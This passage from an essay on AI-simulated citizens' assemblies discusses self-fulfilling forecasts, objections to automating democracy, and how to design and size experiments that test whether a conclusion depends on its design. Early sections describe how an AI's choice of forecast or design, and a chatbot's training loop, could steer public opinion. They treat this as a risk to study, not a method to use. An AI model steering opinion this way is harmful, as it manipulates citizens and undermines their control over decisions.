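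There are also good reasons to look at a result before acting on it. Yudkowsky considered having a "Last Judge," a tolerant and broad-minded person who would see the predicted outcome and could only approve or stop it. This might prevent a catastrophe if the program had gone wrong, but he worried about letting people of the past veto the future. He imagined Americans of 1800 seeing the country in 2000, and thought that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage and might have questioned abolition if it led there.

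How much such a judge can steer the outcome depends on what happens after a rejection. For example, the AI might draw one of the four pension designs at random, and the judge might oppose a higher retirement age. If a rejection leads to another draw, she can keep rejecting until the result is 44% or 48%, so the answer will always be no. If a rejection ends the process, she can block the reform but cannot force a report that the public opposes it. It would be safer still to have someone check the booklet for factual errors before seeing any result.

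### When a forecast changes opinion

An AI can affect the answer even after somebody else has fixed the conditions, because people may react to its forecast. Suppose 40% of the public firmly support raising the retirement age, 40% firmly oppose it, and the remaining 20% will join whichever side a trusted forecast puts ahead. If the AI forecasts 60% support, the undecided people join the supporters and the forecast comes true. A forecast of 40% support would also come true, because they would join the opponents. Since both forecasts would be accurate, an AI that aims only for accuracy has no reason to prefer either, and whatever makes it pick one also determines which side has the majority.

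A milder reaction usually leaves less room for choice. Suppose that support would be 53% without a forecast, and that a published forecast of f changes it to

53 + 0.4 × (f − 50)

A forecast of 53% would then raise support to 54.2%, so it would be slightly too low. The only forecast that comes true is 55%. A forecaster who knew how strongly people react to forecasts could calculate it, but she would have to include the effect of her own announcement.

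People can also react against a forecast. If 45% are firmly in favor, 45% are firmly against, and 10% always side with the predicted minority, publishing a forecast of a majority for either side will make it false. Yudkowsky gives a similar example of someone who will want a banana tomorrow if he doesn't get one, but won't want it if he does. He calls such a wish muddled and would give it less influence over what the AI does.

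In these examples, the forecast is about opinions the public will actually hold. A forecast about a hypothetical assembly is safer, because the imagined members have not heard it. If the AI predicts that 53% of them would support the reform, the public's later opinions can't make that prediction false. But acting on the forecast can change what a later assembly would conclude, which makes that assembly a poor test of whether the forecast was right. A government that relies on the forecast to raise the retirement age may find more support five years later because employers have created lighter jobs for older workers, or less support if many people have become too ill to work.

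Leike's plan could create a loop of this kind. Developers train a chatbot on the conclusions of simulated mini-publics, its answers influence users, and some of those users then take part in the next round of recorded deliberations. Hewitt and colleagues found that the models they tested substantially influenced people's opinions, so the effect could be large. Suppose the system's designs always produce a result eight points above current opinion, and the public moves a tenth of the way toward that result between training rounds. Opinion would rise by 0.8 points a round, or eight points in ten rounds. New recordings would then seem to confirm the system's original conclusions.

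Yudkowsky had noticed the general problem in 2004. CEV's output would be one of the main forces shaping the future that CEV was meant to predict, and he was still working out how to order the calculations to avoid an infinite loop.

### Polls have conditions too

Defenders of AI systems can reply that the same argument would apply to opinion polls. Every poll depends on its wording and its list of answers, but we don't usually say that pollsters choose public opinion. Revel and Pénigaud would agree that no method is free of such choices. An ordinary poll assumes that a small sample can represent everyone. Software such as Polis, which lets participants vote on one another's statements, treats a statement as representative if people who otherwise disagree endorse it. Revel and Pénigaud hold that a collective will does not exist independently of the procedures for representing it, although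 good representations still reflect real changes in what people think.

This reply works against anyone who rejects AI forecasts just because they depend on conditions, but it does not excuse steering. A pollster who tried 20 wordings and published the one her client liked would deserve the same criticism as an AI that tried 20 booklets and did the same.

A poll records what real people said, and if its wording seems slanted, another pollster can ask people from the same population a different question. A simulated deliberation predicts what people would say without asking any of them, so errors in its predictions add to the uncertainty about the effects of its design. If many governments used the same model, its biases would affect all of their forecasts, whereas competing pollsters can contradict one another.

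On the other hand, Leike points out that anyone could rerun a simulated mini-public with different discussion rules, a different voting method or different members and see whether the conclusion changed. Nobody can rerun the Dallas weekend with different witnesses. An open simulation could therefore make the organizers' influence easier to see than in a human assembly, if the simulated people responded to the changes as real people would.

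### Lazar and Manuali's objection

The philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali object to automating democratic procedures even when the automation works well. They argue that parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves, not only because they lead to good decisions. People who disagree about values and have unequal power also need fair and transparent procedures for settling their differences. Lazar and Manuali would therefore keep language models out of formal democratic decisions, though they think the models could help citizens inform themselves and hold leaders to account.

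In Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), which Revel and Pénigaud discuss, a supercomputer called Multivac chooses one "voter of the year," interviews that person briefly and decides who will run the country. Even if Multivac always named the candidate who would have won an election, citizens would no longer exercise power by voting. The same objection applies to the part-time pension reform. All four designs give it a clear majority, so the AI could not reverse the result by picking a design, but citizens would not have made the decision.

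The best response is that, on questions such as whether a chatbot should tell a particular joke, Leike's simulated mini-public would replace decisions by company employees rather than a democratic procedure. No electorate could vote on millions of such questions. The simulation might bring the public's values into decisions that currently leave them out. Leike wants real people to decide larger questions.

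Revel and Pénigaud add that citizens should treat AI summaries of collective opinion as guidance, not as binding decisions. A parliament deciding on pensions could then read a simulated assembly's reasons before debating and voting as usual. This answers the objection when AI only advises, but it also accepts most of what Lazar and Manuali want, since they object mainly to using language models in formal decisions.

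Chatbots are a harder case because once developers have trained a simulated conclusion into a model, it affects every user's answers, including those of people who reject it. Those users can press the button to object, but another simulation built by the same company would consider the objection first. Leike acknowledges that his plan does poorly on legitimacy because people don't actually take part, and that if a decision turns out badly, there is nobody to blame because no person made it. A company could fix some of this by naming the people who approve the conditions and holding them responsible for the results.

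## How to test whether a conclusion depends on its conditions

To find out whether another fair set of conditions would have led an assembly to a different conclusion, somebody has to run several designs with similar people and compare the results. Citizens can't tell just from knowing who approved the conditions, although they then know whom to complain to. Both sides of the issue are more likely to believe the comparison if they accepted the designs before seeing any results.

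### Getting opponents to agree on the designs

Suppose employers and unions want to know whether informed citizens would support raising the retirement age. Each side drafts a booklet, which the other side can reject as unfair if it gives a reason. Independent checkers correct factual errors before the study starts, so that a false claim about savings can't cause the difference the researchers are looking for. The two sides don't have to agree on which booklet is neutral, because the study can use both.

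Scotland has tried a simpler version of this. According to ClimateXChange's *Citizens’ juries on wind farm development in Scotland*, a board representing organizations with a range of opinions on wind farms oversaw three citizens' juries. The juries worked under similar conditions, so the board did not have to approve competing designs.

Researchers who disagree about considered judgment should also write down beforehand whether they expect the two booklets to lead to different levels of support, and whether they expect any difference to remain after the groups swap booklets and talk again. If every design leads to the same conclusion, it matters less who has the authority to choose the design.

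### Running every combination

A factorial experiment varies several things at once and runs every combination of them. For the pension study, the two sides might agree on three choices with two versions each:

- The booklet opens with the public finances or with the health of manual workers.
- Campaigners choose the witnesses, or the members do.
- Moderators sum up each discussion, or the members do.

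That makes eight designs (2 × 2 × 2). The organizers randomly assign people to groups and groups to designs. These invented figures show what support for a higher retirement age might look like:

| Witnesses and summaries | Finances first | Workers' health first |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigners choose, moderators sum up | 56% | 46% |
| Campaigners choose, members sum up | 53% | 49% |
| Members choose, moderators sum up | 58% | 49% |
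| Members choose, members sum up | 57% | 48% |

The columns average 56% and 48%, so the booklet made a difference of 8 points. Support averages 51% where campaigners chose the witnesses and 53% where the members did. The choice of who summed up made a difference of half a point. All three comparisons use every participant. Changing one choice at a time from a standard design would take twice as many people for the same precision.

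The experiment can also show whether one choice changes the effect of another. For example, the booklet might matter only when no witness talks about bricklayers. But detecting a 10-point difference between two effects takes about four times as many people as detecting a 10-point effect, so most studies could find such differences only if they were very large.

### How many people it takes

Suppose support is really 60% with one booklet and 50% with the other. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the number of people who need to read each booklet is

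n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The first bracket combines the usual 5% threshold with the 80% requirement, and the second measures how much yes-or-no answers vary between people. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a 5-point difference takes about four times as many people as detecting a 10-point one.

This treats all 385 people as independent, which they aren't once they have talked to one another. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.05 between members' answers, the number has to grow by a factor of

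1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45

That gives about 557 people, or 56 groups, for each booklet. The whole experiment needs 112 groups and about 1,120 people, or 140 for each of the eight designs. For comparison, Dallas had 523 participants, and Climate Assembly UK had 108 members.

The correlation might be lower. *Effectiveness of public deliberation methods for gathering input on issues in healthcare* (Carman, Mallery and colleagues, 2015) reports values mostly below 0.02 from an American trial with 76 groups. If the correlation were 0.02, 46 groups per booklet would be enough. But nearly all the groups in that trial met for only two to six hours, and people who spend several weekends together may influence one another more.

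Witnesses raise the cost because many groups usually hear them in the same hall. Suppose each event has 70 people in seven groups, and people in different groups at the same event have a correlation of 0.01. The factor then becomes

1 + 9 × 0.05 + 60 × 0.01 = 2.05

The experiment now needs almost 1,600 people in about 24 events, three for each design. Leike estimates that each mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so 24 events would cost at least several million. A ministry that wants advice on pensions will rarely pay that much to learn how far the advice depends on the booklet.

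Online events bring the experiment closer to what organizers already do. The 2021 deliberative poll on climate and energy had 104 small groups, nearly as many as the basic version of the experiment needs. Software moderated the discussions, so organizers could have given half the groups different moderation rules at little extra cost. In one format in the trial by Carman and colleagues, groups sent in questions and listened to experts' recorded answers. Such recordings would let organizers give each group different witnesses without booking another hall.

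### A rule fixed in advance

With enough questions, some differences will look significant by chance. Participants in Dallas rated 47 proposals, so testing three design choices on each would give 141 comparisons. About seven of these would pass the 5% threshold even if the design had no effect. The researchers therefore need to state beforehand the main question and the rule for deciding whether its answer is robust.

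It would be a mistake to base that rule on the highest and lowest of the eight results. With 140 people per design, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 14 points between them, more than the 12 points in the table. A better rule uses the averages. If the three effects simply add up, the estimate for the least favorable design is the overall average minus half of each effect:

52 − (8 + 2 + 0.5) / 2 ≈ 47%

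The most favorable design comes out at about 57%. Each estimate has a margin of error of about 7 points. The rule could then be:

- The majority is robust if both estimates, with their margins, are on the same side of 50%.
- It depends on the design if they are on opposite sides.
- Otherwise the study has not settled the matter.

In this example, support under the least favorable design is between 40% and 54%, so the study does not establish whether the majority would hold under that design, although the booklet probably had some effect. If average support had been 65% and the three effects had been the same, even the least favorable design would have had at least 53% support, and the majority would be robust. The experiment is therefore better at confirming a large majority than at determining whether a narrow one would flip.

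### Where experiments run into trouble

The trial by Carman and colleagues shows that even a large experiment can leave the effects of particular conditions unclear. They randomly assigned people either to read at home about the use of medical evidence or to join one of four kinds of deliberation. Of the participants, 961 deliberated and 377 only read. The deliberations ranged from a single two-hour meeting to a 20-hour panel with seven experts.

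Only the 20-hour panels detectably increased agreement that patients and doctors should put evidence before preferences. The extra time, the experts and the larger groups could each explain this. The result also comes from only about four panels, since 98 people took part in panels of 24 to 30.

The researchers planned the trial to detect differences of half a standard deviation between a single format and reading alone. On a yes-or-no question with opinion near 50%, that is about 25 percentage points. They reasoned that smaller differences would not matter to sponsors choosing between formats with very different costs. This threshold is sensible for choosing a format, but a much smaller effect can reverse a close majority.

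In *The Lessons and Limitations of Experiments in Democratic Deliberation*, Gastil (2018) asks researchers to isolate single features instead of comparing whole formats. One experiment he praises did this with 12 Finnish groups discussing energy policy. Half ended with a secret ballot and half had to write a joint statement. The groups that wrote a statement gained more knowledge.

Gastil doubts that any experiment can test the full theory of deliberation under realistic conditions. He compares it with the psychologist Irving Janis's theory of groupthink, which says that several conditions combine to produce bad group decisions. One reviewer calculated that a full test of Janis's theory, with two levels of every variable and ten groups of three for each combination, would need 7,680 people, which corresponds to eight variables (2⁸ × 30).

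A test of design sensitivity can be smaller because it doesn't need a precise result for every combination. Researchers can run a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations and still estimate each variable's average effect, if the variables don't interact strongly. Groupthink theory is about such interactions, so this method wouldn't work for testing it.

Other limits are harder to get around. Gastil points out that a democratic group should have some control over its own procedures, and that a voting rule imposed by a researcher lacks the authority of one written into law. Members might resent a two-thirds rule set by a professor even if they would accept the same rule from parliament. We also learn little from an experiment about places unlike the one where it took place. In Colombia, severe distrust after years of conflict undermined even careful deliberation.

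Measuring opinion before a discussion may change the result. In an experiment in Geneva on the political rights of foreigners, people who did not state their positions before the discussion changed their minds the most, largely under the influence of their groups. A private questionnaire commits people less than a public statement does, but the organizers of Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review avoid asking beforehand for fear of biasing participants. The pension study could let a random quarter of its groups skip the first survey and see whether they reach different conclusions.

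### Cheaper tests

Some organizers already run several panels on the same question. *Public Participation in Decision Making* (Renn, Webler and colleagues, 1993) describes a West German project from the 1980s in which 24 panels of about 25 people, drawn from seven communities, spent four days assessing energy policies. All 24 rejected the scenario with a high energy supply and favored conservation and efficiency.

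If the panels were independent, we can be 95% confident that at least 88% of further panels run in the same way would also reject that scenario (0.88²⁴ ≈ 0.05). But a parliamentary commission had defined the scenarios, and every panel followed a standardized information program. Some of the project's reviewers worried about manipulation, and the 24 matching verdicts do not rule it out, because a slanted program would have affected every panel.

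Giving half the panels a different program would have been a much better test, at little extra cost. Planning cells, a format developed in Germany in the 1970s, regularly provide this opportunity because they consist of a series of concurrent four-day meetings (Hendriks, 2005).

Parallel panels can also vary the population instead of the design. Roberts and Escobar (2015), in *Involving communities in deliberation*, studied the three Scottish juries on wind farms, which did the same task in different places. The juries had 15, 14 and 18 members (Escobar, 2015). Comparing two groups of about 15 can reliably detect only differences of about 50 percentage points or more, even before allowing for members' influence on one another. With one jury in each place, nobody could tell whether a smaller difference came from the place, the people or the way the conversation went.

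A split briefing gives half the groups a different booklet and costs little more than printing the second version. An event the size of the Dallas poll could reliably detect a gap of about 16 points this way. That is a crude test, but organizers could combine results from several events. Seven polls with 16 groups each, the number in New Haven, would provide the 112 groups that the experiment needs. Because the polls would cover different topics, the combined result would show how much briefings usually matter, but not whether a particular conclusion about pensions depends on the briefing.

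South Korea came close to running such a test in 2017, when it printed two versions of the book on the nuclear reactors, each with a different side's chapters first. If the commission handed out the versions at random and recorded who got which, it could have compared the survey answers of the two groups of readers. Outsiders can't make that comparison because the answers haven't been released.

Repeating an event with the same design and new people shows how much results vary by chance. If two assemblies with the same design finish 6 points apart, a 6-point gap between two different designs could also be due to chance. Repeating an event with the same people is harder because they remember one another. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* (2021), Hu, Whiting and Bernstein changed the pseudonyms that members of online juries saw, so that they would not realize they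 had deliberated together before. Organizers could use the same method to give one group two kinds of briefing on similar questions, though its members would still remember the arguments.

### Checking a simulator

Human experiments on design would also provide a proper test for simulated deliberation. An organizer who wants to compare booklets needs a simulator that predicts the effect of changing the booklet, which is different from predicting one final percentage. Here are two imaginary simulators beside the invented human results:

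| | Finances first | Workers' health first | Effect of the booklet |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 48% | 8 points |
| Simulator A | 56% | 55% | 1 point |
| Simulator B | 41% | 34% | 7 points |

Anyone who had run only the finances-first design would think Simulator A was perfect. Simulator B is about 15 points too low both times, but it would be far more useful for choosing between booklets.

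The simulated Korean poll produced a misleading match. After reading the summaries, agents based on Qwen-3.8-flash ended 2 points away from the real panel's level of support for the reactors, but only because their support had fallen sharply while the panel's had risen. Jang and colleagues could see this because they compared the agents with the panel at each stage. But the real poll had only one overall design, so their test could not show whether a model would predict the effect of changing that design.

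A direct test would use 20 or 30 design changes that researchers had already tried on people. Developers could adjust their simulator using some of the results. They would then stop changing the model, profiles and prompts, and predict the remaining effects before anyone published the human results. Those results need to be unpublished because all six models in the Korean test already had information about how the real poll had ended. The remaining changes should include some of a new kind, such as a different set of witnesses if the developers had adjusted the simulator using only changes to booklets.

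The score could be the average gap between the predicted and the human effects. Many design changes may do very little, in which case a program that always predicted no effect would score well. A simulator has to beat that program to be worth using. Even a perfect simulator would miss by about 3 points on average if each human experiment had 557 people on each side, because the human results also contain chance error. One comparison is therefore not enough to judge a simulator. The margin of error around the 8-point effect in the table is about 7 points, so the human results could not clearly rule out even Simulator A's prediction of 1 point.

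### What an honest report would contain

An assembly's report usually gives one conclusion, reached under one design. A report on the pension experiment should also give:

- the range of results across the designs (46% to 58%), beside the range that chance alone would produce
- the number of designs with a majority in favor (four) and against (four), and the verdict under the rule fixed in advance
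- the names of the people who proposed, approved and paid for the designs
- every design they rejected or abandoned, who rejected it and why, including any they had first tried on a simulator

Even basic information is sometimes missing. *A Critical Assessment of the Two Previous Public Deliberation Workshops* examines two events that South Korea's national health insurer held for 30 people each. The official documents are not public and contain only summarized survey results, so further analysis isn't possible. Unsuccessful events are also hard to learn from. In *The failure to examine failures in democratic innovation*, Spada and Ryan found that the vast majority of empirical studies in top political science journals over ten years focused on best practices.

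The list of rejected designs matters because a test can show that a conclusion is robust only across the designs it included. Organizers could make almost any result look robust by choosing eight designs that hardly differ. Having opponents choose the designs makes this harder, but opponents can still agree to exclude one. Employers and unions, for example, might both reject a booklet that proposes more immigration instead of later retirement. If the report prints that booklet with the reasons for rejecting it, another team can give it to new groups and see whether support changes.
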